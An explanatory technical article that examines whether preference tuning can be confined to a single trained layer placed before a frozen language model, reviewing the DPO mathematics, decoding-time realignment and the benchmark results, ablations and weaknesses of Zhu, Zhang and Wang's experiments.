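# Can preference alignment be achieved by changing only a language model's input embeddings?

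## Embeddings, layers and preference tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer in ways people approve of. The last part of this further training is usually preference tuning. People, or a judge model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. In this literature, "alignment" mostly means the result of preference tuning, which is much narrower than a guarantee of safe behaviour.

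Preference tuning normally changes weights throughout the model. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) froze a model, put one new layer in front of it and trained only that layer. They reported benchmark scores roughly on par with those from tuning the whole model. They say the new layer maps the vectors that represent the input text into an "aligned space", which the frozen model then processes. If that is right, much of the effect of preference tuning may come from changing how the input is represented.

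Studies of tuned models mostly find the change deeper than the input layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, traced the effect to middle layers and found little in the early ones. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, found preference signals strongest in early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which confines training to blocks of layers, favours intermediate depth. It is far from clear that these studies and the input-layer result all measure the same thing, so they may not contradict each other.

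### From a prompt to a probability

A tokeniser splits the prompt "Which bank is open today?" into tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words, and gives each a number. The number is the index of a row in the token embedding table, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river. The rows for the prompt's tokens, in the order of the text, form the input embeddings, the sequence of vectors that enters the first transformer layer.

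Each layer then does two things to the vectors. Writing $h_{\ell-1}$ for what enters layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ for what leaves it, the steps in the Llama and Qwen models that Zhu, Zhang and Wang used are

$$h'_{\ell-1} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h'_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h'_{\ell-1}))$$

RMSNorm only rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "open", it computes a weight for every token up to that point, including "bank", and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "bank" can reflect the words before it but not the words after it, because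 attention in these models doesn't use later tokens. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

Both equations add the component's output to the old vector. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a layer change a vector without discarding what was there. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total as a shared stream, from which each attention and MLP component takes its input and to which it adds its output. A vector altered at the model's input therefore stays in the sum as a separate term and also changes what every later component computes.

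After the last layer, a matrix called the LM head converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The model produces one token this way, and the token then goes back in at the bottom. If it is "The", the row for "The" joins the input embeddings and the layers run again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is thus a product over its tokens:

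$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Each token a language model generates is fed back in as input, so a layer placed before the model processes every token of the response as well as the prompt. The layer can therefore act again at each step, on text the model has just produced, and its effect need not fade as the response grows.

### What preference tuning optimises

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example responses to teach it the form of an answer. The SFT model then serves as the reference model. Preference tuning starts from it, and a penalty discourages the tuned model from moving far from it. Developers still use this recipe. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a model family from the French company Mistral, describes SFT followed by an online form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the developers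 sample two responses from the model as it trains and have a reward model rank them. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO against a fixed reference and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models whose developers used it.

DPO itself comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began from the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then trains the language model on the objective

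$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

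The objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Each response's new probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The second has a reward higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2$, about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, to about 4.9, so the second response's probability rises to about 0.83. Raising it to 1 would increase the expected reward, but the KL penalty would increase by more. If the first response's reward is zero, the objective is about 0.63 at the optimum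 and about 0.54 at probability 1. Doubling $\beta$ to 1 would reduce the second response's optimal probability to about 0.64.

For real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the optimum for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In a difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs only the preferred response $y_w$, the rejected response $y_l$ and the two models' probabilities for them:

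$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula no longer contains a separate reward model. In the two-response example, a reward advantage of 1 means that people choose the second response with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. DPO fits the tuned model to that probability, and the generation probability of 0.83 follows from it. The size of each training step depends on how badly the current model misorders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

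These formulas contain no term for a layer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for whichever parameters the experimenter trains, which could be all of them, a few small matrices or one new layer at the bottom. Frozen layers still affect training because the error signal has to pass back through them to reach a trainable input layer, so what that layer learns is specific to the frozen layers above it. The formulas do not establish whether training a restricted set of parameters can come close to the optimum, which assumes a model that can represent any distribution.

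The form of the optimum gives some reason to think a small change might have a large effect, because it reweights responses that the reference model can already produce. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between behaviour that a model can reach and behaviour that it shows reliably, and they argue that in many settings further training only has to make the behaviour reliable. This argument is weaker when $\beta$ is small, because the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes enormous and raises the probability of responses that the reference model would almost never have given.

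### Four ways to change the input

"Changing only the input embeddings" could describe at least four interventions.

An experimenter could train a new token embedding table and leave all the layers alone. Every vocabulary item would get a new vector, still one per item and still blind to context. (Some models reuse the table as the LM head. In those the experimenter would have to separate the two matrices first, or the change would alter the output end as well.)

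A soft prompt places trained vectors in front of the embedded text and leaves the embedding table unchanged. This is usually called prompt tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes it from prefix tuning, a related method, because prompt tuning joins the new vectors to the input embeddings only. The vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary.

Rewriting the prompt's text is more restrictive, because every vector must come from an existing row of the embedding table. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts several such methods as alignment without training the model: system prompts, worked examples in the prompt, retrieved text, and BPO, which trains a second model to improve prompts.

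Zhu, Zhang and Wang's method adds a context-dependent layer before the model, which Zhu, Xie and colleagues later called a layer adapter in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). The layer has its own attention and MLP, so its output vector for "bank" can differ between a question about a loan and one about a river.

| Change | Vector of an ordinary token on entering the original first layer | How the change reaches the model's own response |
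|---|---|---|
| New embedding table | New, and the same in every context | Each generated token enters with its new vector |
| Soft prompt | Unchanged | Attention draws on the trained vectors at every step |
| Rewritten text prompt | Unchanged | Attention draws on the new wording at every step |
| Added input layer | New, and dependent on the preceding text | Each generated token passes through the added layer |

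Only the new table strictly changes the token embeddings. The other three change the sequence of vectors that the original first layer receives, which is the looser sense of "input embeddings" and the one that most of the experiments concern. An added layer can change a given text's vectors in many ways that a new table cannot, and in principle, if it is large enough, it can also make any change that a table can. Its success therefore doesn't show how well a new table alone would work.

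### Three meanings of "localised"

The claim that alignment is localised at some place in a model has at least three meanings, and each calls for a different experiment.

Saying that preference alignment happens in one part of a model may mean that training only that part is enough. To test this, an experimenter freezes the rest of the model, runs preference tuning on that part, and compares the result with full tuning. Results from tuning only an added input layer are evidence of this kind.

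A claim that preference tuning acts on a particular part of a model may mean that ordinary training changes that part. To test this, an experimenter trains all the weights, then looks for where they changed or where the hidden states differ between the reference model and the tuned one. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that tests what information can be read from the hidden states at each layer. Sinha and colleagues relied partly on probes. A probe can show that information about preferences is present at a layer, but not that the model's output depends on it.

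Saying that a behaviour is located in one part of a model may also mean that the behaviour causally depends on that part. Testing this requires intervening in a running model. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run or another model and measures how the output changes. Chaudhury used this method to compare a base model with its tuned counterpart. Zhang and colleagues also set the output of single components to zero and recorded whether the preferred behaviour became stronger or weaker.

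These meanings differ in practice. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where causal tracing, a form of patching, located a fact in the model GPT-J gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit to change that fact. They studied factual knowledge, and preferences might behave differently. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a case closer to alignment. They used a preference-tuning objective to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by training edits at only 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Randomly chosen heads often worked as well as heads selected by probes, and both came close to the results of training across all the heads, so a successful edit at some heads does not show that those heads matter more than others.

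Patching hidden states can lead an experimenter to locate a behaviour in the middle of a model even though training changed no weights there. Suppose the experimenter trains only an added input layer, runs the tuned and original models on the same text, and copies the hidden states at every position from the middle of the tuned model into the original. The layers above that point are identical in both models, so the original's output will match the tuned model's exactly.

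## Preference tuning confined to one layer before a frozen model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained an added input layer of this kind on four language models and called the result CLM, an alignment-controllable language model, in a March 2025 paper. Zhu and colleagues' June 2025 paper on the layer adapter, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, called their way of running the layer InRa (inference-time realignment) and added experiments on reasoning models. They withdrew the March paper in January 2026, saying they had retitled and resubmitted it. The added layer's main benchmark scores are identical in the two papers, so those scores come from one experiment and the June paper does not replicate them.

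### A copied layer that starts as an identity map

Zhu and colleagues start with an SFT model, copy its first transformer layer, and insert the copy between the embeddings and the original first layer. (In the introduction to the March paper they write that they copy the last layer, but in its method section and in the later paper they describe copying the first.) They chose the bottom of the model because they had found in an earlier test that preference tuning worked better there than at the top.

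They then set two of the copy's weight matrices to zero. One is $W_{\text{out}}$, the last matrix in the attention component, and the other is $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix in the MLP. Write $h_0$ for the input embeddings, $c$ for what the attention heads compute before $W_{\text{out}}$ acts, and $g$ for what the MLP computes before $W_{\text{down}}$ acts. The copy's two steps become

$$h'_0 = h_0 + W_{\text{out}}\,c = h_0 + 0 = h_0$$

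$$h_{\text{new}} = h'_0 + W_{\text{down}}\,g = h_0 + 0 = h_0$$

The residual connection carries the old vector through and the zeroed matrices add nothing to it, so the original first layer receives the same vectors as before. Nothing above it has changed, so a 32-layer model has become a 33-layer model with identical logits.

The copied layer can learn even though $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ start at zero. The gradient for $W_{\text{out}}$, which determines how training changes that matrix, is the error signal from above multiplied by $c$, which isn't zero because the copy keeps all the original layer's other weights. The first training step therefore changes $W_{\text{out}}$, and it changes $W_{\text{down}}$ for the same reason. The weights that feed into these two matrices get no gradient on that step, because their error signal has to come back through a matrix of zeros, but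 they start to change on the next one. If Zhu and colleagues had zeroed every matrix in the layer, $c$ and $g$ would also have been zero and the layer would never have changed.

During training they freeze all the original layers and the LM head and run DPO on the added layer alone, so any change in the model's behavior comes from that layer. The identity start suits DPO well because the tuned model and the reference model give every response the same probability at the first step. Both log ratios in the DPO loss are then zero, and the loss for every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, about 0.69.

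Other methods also set some weights to zero at the start of training. LoRA trains small low-rank additions to a model's weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Each addition is the product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero. *AdapterTune* (2026) describes small trainable modules inside a frozen image classifier, each with a last projection that starts at zero. Starting from zeros gave lower variance between runs than starting from small random values, although the random values had a slightly higher average score in the setting compared.

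### The models, the data and the judge

Zhu and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. They first ran SFT on UltraChat, a collection of multi-turn dialogues, updating all of each model's weights to produce its reference model. Starting from the reference model, they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs meant to reflect helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, once with all the weights trainable and once with only the added layer trainable. Every run made one pass through its data with a batch size of 128.

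They scored the models on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the model's response to each open-ended request with a fixed baseline model's response, and the score is the win rate. Because judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate without that bias. In MT-Bench, the judge grades the model's response in each turn of a set of two-turn conversations out of ten.

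Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in every evaluation. The benchmarks' public leaderboards use other judges, so the scores below can only be compared with each other. The judge also belongs to the same family as two of the models it graded, which could inflate their scores relative to those of the two Llama models. This bias should matter much less when comparing two ways of tuning the same model.

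### Scores against full preference tuning

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT only | 2.83 | 2.42 | 2.0 | 6.39 | 5.53 |
| | Full DPO | 11.44 | 10.47 | 11.6 | 6.98 | 6.51 |
| | Added layer | 11.53 | 11.93 | 11.0 | 7.11 | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT only | 3.06 | 2.79 | 3.6 | 6.99 | 6.43 |
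| | Full DPO | 20.16 | 15.02 | 26.2 | 7.66 | 7.28 |
| | Added layer | 20.45 | 17.86 | 24.4 | 7.46 | 7.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT only | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.8 | 6.85 | 5.30 |
| | Full DPO | 8.38 | 8.36 | 15.6 | 7.49 | 6.68 |
| | Added layer | 9.13 | 10.50 | 14.8 | 7.51 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT only | 5.42 | 3.59 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| | Full DPO | 25.20 | 20.92 | 45.5 | 8.21 | 7.80 |
| | Added layer | 25.74 | 25.83 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |

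On Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained with SFT alone wins 3.06% of the length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons. Full DPO raises this to 20.16%, and the added layer raises it to 20.45%. On Arena-Hard, full DPO scores higher, with 26.2% compared to 24.4% for the added layer. Across all four models, the added layer scores slightly higher than full DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval and slightly lower on Arena-Hard, where it achieves between 92% and 99% of full DPO's gain over SFT.

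Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of prompts alone. Zhu and colleagues also report only one run per configuration. The gains over SFT, however, are far larger than any plausible noise, and they appear in two model families at two sizes each. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication.

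On Qwen2.5-7B, the raw AlpacaEval win rate is 25.83% with the added layer and 20.92% for the fully tuned model. Nearly all of that lead disappears under length control, which suggests that responses with the added layer were longer.

Models with similar scores can write different text. Zhu and colleagues show three models' answers to a request for the most popular city in the United States. The SFT model named New York in one sentence. The fully tuned model listed the ten largest cities with their populations, much of it in lower case. The model with the added layer wrote several paragraphs on New York's landmarks, nightlife and transport.

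The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B slightly overstates the added layer's performance relative to full DPO. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of the penalty weight $\beta$, and they write that they report the best configuration for each method, but the full-DPO row in the table uses $\beta=0.01$. In a separate test of settings, full DPO at $\beta=0.005$ reached 26.94% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 46.7% on Arena-Hard, higher than both that row and the added layer. The added layer trails these scores by 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the claim of comparable performance still holds.

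This result holds only if each method is tuned separately, though. At $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, full DPO scored 45.5% on Arena-Hard and the added layer 33.2%. With $\beta$ at 0.005 and a learning rate ten times higher, full DPO fell to 9.7%, while the added layer scored 39.9%. Across the four combinations that Zhu and colleagues tried on this model, the layer's score stayed between 33.2% and 45.1%, a much narrower range than full DPO's. They suggest using the layer to find good settings with less compute before running full DPO. Both methods did best with the same combination, but full DPO's second-best combination was the worst of the four for the layer, so a developer who used this shortcut could discard a good setting.

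A strong penalty removes most of the benefit. With the added layer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.5% on Arena-Hard at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 25.4% at $\beta=0.01$. Full DPO would probably also score lower at $\beta=0.1$, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that score.

### LoRA, random starts and extra layers

Three further comparisons bear on why the added layer works. All the figures for LoRA and for random starts come from Qwen2.5-7B.

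| Method | Parameters trained | Training time | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO | 7,264 million | 3 h 35 min | 25.20 | 45.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 million | 1 h 50 min | 22.04 | 41.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 million | 1 h 50 min | 24.97 | 42.5 |
| Added layer | 222 million | 50 min | 25.74 | 45.1 |

The added layer has about 3% of the parameters that full DPO trains, and it took less than a quarter of the time to train. It also outperformed LoRA at both ranks on these two benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, and they may well be right from an engineering standpoint.

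The result is weaker evidence that the input is special. Rank-8 LoRA has less than a tenth of the added layer's parameters but recovers about 89% of full DPO's gain on Arena-Hard, so small changes elsewhere in the model can evidently produce most of the gain too. LoRA was also sensitive to its learning rate. At $5\times10^{-7}$, which suited the other two methods, its scores barely differed from the SFT scores. They were best at $5\times10^{-6}$ and lower again at $2\times10^{-5}$ and above. The experimenters tried no rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, so LoRA might have scored a few points higher with better tuning.

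The random-start comparison replaces the identity copy with a layer of random weights. Before training, this layer adds noise to every embedding, so the model no longer matches its own reference. Training has to correct for this noise while also learning the preferences. The random-start model scored 36.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 45.1% for the identity copy and 8.3% for the SFT model. The starting point therefore matters, but the random start still achieved about three quarters of the identity copy's gain over the SFT model.

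These arms differ in two ways, because the identity copy has zeroed outputs and also inherits trained weights inside the layer. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for a layer with random internal weights and zeroed outputs, which would have separated the two effects. *AdapterTune* sets up its modules this way.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more trained layers would help. On Llama-3.1-8B, they put one, two and three copies of the layer in front of the model and trained all the copies together. Length-controlled AlpacaEval was 17.66% with one layer, 14.27% with two and 14.78% with three, while Arena-Hard was 25.4%, 24.7% and 23.4%. (The one-layer scores differ from those in the main table because the settings differ.) Llama-3.2-3B also did best with one layer. They kept the learning rate and $\beta$ fixed, and a deeper stack may need different values, so this doesn't establish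 that one layer is the ideal number. But it does make it unlikely that the single layer was limited by having too few trainable parameters.

### Mixing the outputs with λ

Zhu and colleagues built the layer so that users could adjust the strength of alignment after training, much as they can already adjust sampling temperature. That purpose has little to do with where in the model alignment is located.

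The idea comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, who started from the difficulty of choosing $\beta$. Normally a developer has to retrain to try another value. Their method, DeRa, avoids this by using the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$ changes it to $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the old multiplier raised to the power $\lambda$. In terms of the two models' probabilities,

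$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

Someone who already has the reference model and one tuned model could therefore work out what tuning at another strength would have given. The obstacle is again a normalising constant that nobody can compute. DeRa sidesteps it by applying the formula to one token at a time, which is an approximation. Powers of probabilities become multiples of logits, so with $z$ for a model's logits at step $t$ the rule is

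$$\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_t^{\mathrm{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,z_t^{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

In a two-token vocabulary with reference logits (2, 1) and aligned logits (1, 2), the reference model gives the second token a probability of 0.27. At $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture is (1.5, 1.5) and the two tokens are equally likely. At $\lambda=1$, only the aligned logits remain, and the second token has a probability of 0.73. At $\lambda=2$, doubling the aligned logits and subtracting the reference logits gives (0, 3) and a probability of 0.95. Values between 0 and 1 therefore interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 move the logits beyond the aligned model in the same direction as training. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 approximates training with half the $\beta$.

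DeRa needs two complete models in memory. With an added layer, one is enough, because skipping that layer gives the reference model. Zhu and colleagues send the input embeddings along two paths, one through the added layer and one around it. They run both paths separately through all the frozen layers and combine only the final logits. Merging the paths in the early layers damaged the output and often produced long runs of exclamation marks. Keeping them separate doubles the size of the key-value cache (the stored attention data for earlier tokens) and slows generation.

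Increasing $\lambda$ generally raises scores, but not always. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard score rises from 14.0% at $\lambda=0.5$ to 24.4% at 1, 29.8% at 1.5 and 34.3% at 2, well above full DPO's 26.2%. Qwen2.5-7B peaks at 50.8% with $\lambda=1.5$. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score falls from 9.13% at $\lambda=1$ to 7.15% at 2.

Only the results at $\lambda=1$ test whether changing the input is enough. At any other value, the final probabilities also depend on a second run of the reference model and on combining the two sets of logits, which is an intervention at the output. The 34.3% is therefore not evidence that changing the input layer is enough. At $\lambda=1$ the reference path has zero weight, so an operator could omit it and the extra cache.

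The other values are still informative, because they show that the added layer and full DPO learned different things. If the two tuned models produced the same logits, mixing either with the same reference model at $\lambda=2$ would give the same result. On Qwen2.5-7B, DeRa with the fully tuned model reached 58.0% on Arena-Hard, and the added layer reached 50.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were 28.63% and 20.90%. These are much wider gaps than at $\lambda=1$. (DeRa's AlpacaEval figures for the two smaller models are identical to each other to two decimal places, probably through a copying error, so they are best left aside.)

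### Losses on second turns and arithmetic

The added layer left Qwen2.5-7B worse at follow-up questions than it had been before preference tuning. The model's second-turn MT-Bench score is 7.01 after SFT, 7.80 after full DPO and 6.70 with the added layer. The added layer's score drops further as $\lambda$ rises, to 5.58 at $\lambda=2$. The comparison with LoRA does not show this loss, because the MT-Bench score of 8.21 that Zhu and colleagues list there for both full DPO and the added layer covers only the first turn.

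In one failed MT-Bench conversation, the model first correctly solved a logic puzzle about five coloured cars in a row of parking spaces. The second turn asked for the car colours in order from last to first, but the model ignored the puzzle and listed car colours by general popularity, starting with black and white. It gave the right order when the experimenters added "According to the above passage" to the question. The model could therefore still use the earlier text, but it had become less likely to do so unprompted.

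Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. UltraFeedback contains only single-turn dialogues, so in their view training the layer on it improved answers to isolated instructions but weakened the reference model's tendency to keep to the context. To test this, they ran a second epoch of SFT on the multi-turn UltraChat data before training the layer. The second-turn score at $\lambda=1$ was then 7.39, against 7.20 for the new SFT model, so the layer no longer lowered the score. They concluded that this confirmed their explanation.

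Single-turn data doesn't seem to be the whole reason for the second-turn gap, because full DPO used the same data and raised the second-turn score from 7.01 to 7.80. Even with its outputs extrapolated to $\lambda=2$, the fully tuned model scored 8.28. Confining the training to the input layer, or the settings used for it, must also contribute. The second-epoch test doesn't show whether the gap closed, because it has no full-DPO arm. It may also have used a different model, since the caption names Qwen2-7B, an earlier release than Qwen2.5-7B.

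The other three models did not have this loss. Their second-turn scores with the added layer are all above SFT and within 0.15 points of full DPO. The loss may be specific to one model or one training run.

Lowering $\lambda$ for the second turn also recovers most of the second-turn score lost on Qwen2.5-7B. The score was 7.61 with $\lambda=1$ for the first response and $\lambda=0$ for the second, which means the original SFT model wrote the second response after reading the aligned model's first answer. The drop therefore seems to come from processing the second turn through the added layer, not from having an aligned first answer in the context.

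Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 82.22% after SFT to 72.71% with the added layer and 65.50% at $\lambda=2$. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which fits the drop on the general-knowledge test MMLU (71.39% to 70.37%) better than the drop of nearly ten points on GSM8K. They publish no GSM8K score for full DPO, so their results don't show whether the input layer caused the loss or whether any form of preference tuning on UltraFeedback would have. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GSM8K score rose from 57.01% to 60.65% at $\lambda=1$. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by two to three points on both models.

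### The same layer under other training objectives

The layer can be trained with SFT instead of DPO. Zhu and colleagues put one in front of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and trained the layer on short solutions with the reasoning left out. At $\lambda=1$, the model's average output on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, shrank from 10,576 tokens to 619, and its accuracy fell from 51.67% to 11.25%.

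The drop in accuracy is roughly what one would expect from a model that has stopped working problems through, so it is only weak evidence of the damage an input layer does by itself. The change in length is more interesting, because one trained layer at the bottom was enough to switch off, for the full length of a response, a behavior that the developers had trained into the whole network. Setting $\lambda$ to $-0.25$ pushed the model away from the short style and raised accuracy to 55.00%, but this again involves mixing outputs.

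The March paper includes a small reinforcement learning experiment. Zhu and colleagues trained a chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B for about 770 steps on 32 mathematics problems, with a rule-based reward for correct answers, and tested it on the same 32. At $\lambda=1$ it solved 15, up from 12. Because the test was so small and included no new problems, the result shows little more than that the method runs with a different reward.

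### What kind of change the layer makes

Because the added layer has its own attention, it can do much more than replace each word's vector with a better one. It may, for instance, detect that a user is asking for advice and mark the later positions accordingly. The claim that the layer maps token embeddings into an aligned space, taken literally, suggests only the word-by-word replacement.

A simple variant would show how much the layer's ability to move information between positions matters. If the experimenters kept $W_{\text{out}}$ at zero throughout training and trained only the MLP, the layer would lose that ability. Llama and Qwen models encode word order only in attention, so each token's output vector would then depend on the token alone, and the layer would be equivalent to a new token embedding table. The published ablations don't include this variant.

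SFT had already updated every frozen layer on a large set of conversations before the new layer was added. The new layer therefore supplied only the last stage of training, on top of a model that could already hold a dialogue. The gain from that stage is large on the benchmarks used here, where the SFT models win fewer than one in ten comparisons. But the experiment gives no reason to think that an input layer alone could turn a base model into an assistant.

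The evidence for an "aligned space" is a single plot. Zhu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a piece of text before and after the added layer, using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects long vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. They conclude that the layer moves the embeddings to aligned counterparts rather than lifting them into a higher dimension. The residual connection already rules out a higher dimension, because it forces the layer's output to have the same dimension as its input. A plot of this kind can show that the embeddings moved, but not whether the layer translates the text into vectors the model already associates with good answers or leaves the text's meaning alone and adds a separate signal for later layers to act on.

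The three main benchmarks reward helpful, well-presented answers to ordinary requests, and none measures whether a model refuses harmful ones. The only evidence on refusals is one example in the appendix to the March paper, in which a user asks how to break into a car. The SFT model replied that it wasn't sure it understood the question. With the added layer at $\lambda=1$, the model declined and pointed the user to other help. At $\lambda=0.5$, it declined but also listed several common break-in methods.

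## The same preference training placed at different depths

The added input layer matched full preference tuning, but small LoRA changes spread through the whole model also recovered most of the gain. Neither result shows whether the bottom of a model is a better place to train than anywhere else. That requires running the same training at several depths and comparing the outcomes. Zhu and colleagues compared the two ends of a model and found the bottom far better. *Hierarchical Alignment* covered the whole depth and found the best place nearer the middle. In one of the models it tested, training at the bottom achieved almost nothing by the paper's main measure.

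### Bottom layers against top layers

Zhu and colleagues ran DPO on a few of the original layers of their two Llama models and froze everything else. In separate runs they trained the first layer, the first three, the last layer and the last three, always with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.01$.

| Model | Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
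|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (SFT only) | 2.83 | 2.0 |
| | Last layer | 3.52 | 4.0 |
| | Last three | 1.85 | 4.7 |
| | First layer | 9.49 | 9.8 |
| | First three | 9.24 | 11.7 |
| | All | 11.44 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (SFT only) | 3.06 | 3.6 |
| | Last layer | 4.03 | 8.2 |
| | Last three | 4.05 | 10.4 |
| | First layer | 14.94 | 24.8 |
| | First three | 16.38 | 25.3 |
| | All | 20.16 | 26.2 |

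On Llama-3.1-8B, training only the first layer gives a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 14.94%, while training only the last gives 4.03%, barely above the SFT model. On Arena-Hard, training the first layer recovers about 94% of full DPO's gain over SFT, and training the last recovers about 20%. Training three layers instead of one makes little difference at either end, and the 3B model shows the same pattern.

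These scores also suggest that a new layer isn't necessary. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, training the added input layer gave the 8B model 17.66% on AlpacaEval and 25.4% on Arena-Hard, only a little more than training the original first layer did. Training the original first layer doesn't change the input embeddings, only the vectors that enter the second layer. So most of the benefit seems to come from making a change very early in the model, and it matters less whether that change first affects the vectors entering the original first layer or those entering the second.

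The main weakness of this test is that it uses a single learning rate, ten times the one Zhu and colleagues eventually chose on Llama-3.1-8B for both full DPO and the added layer. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a rate that high more than halved full DPO's length-controlled score at $\beta=0.01$.

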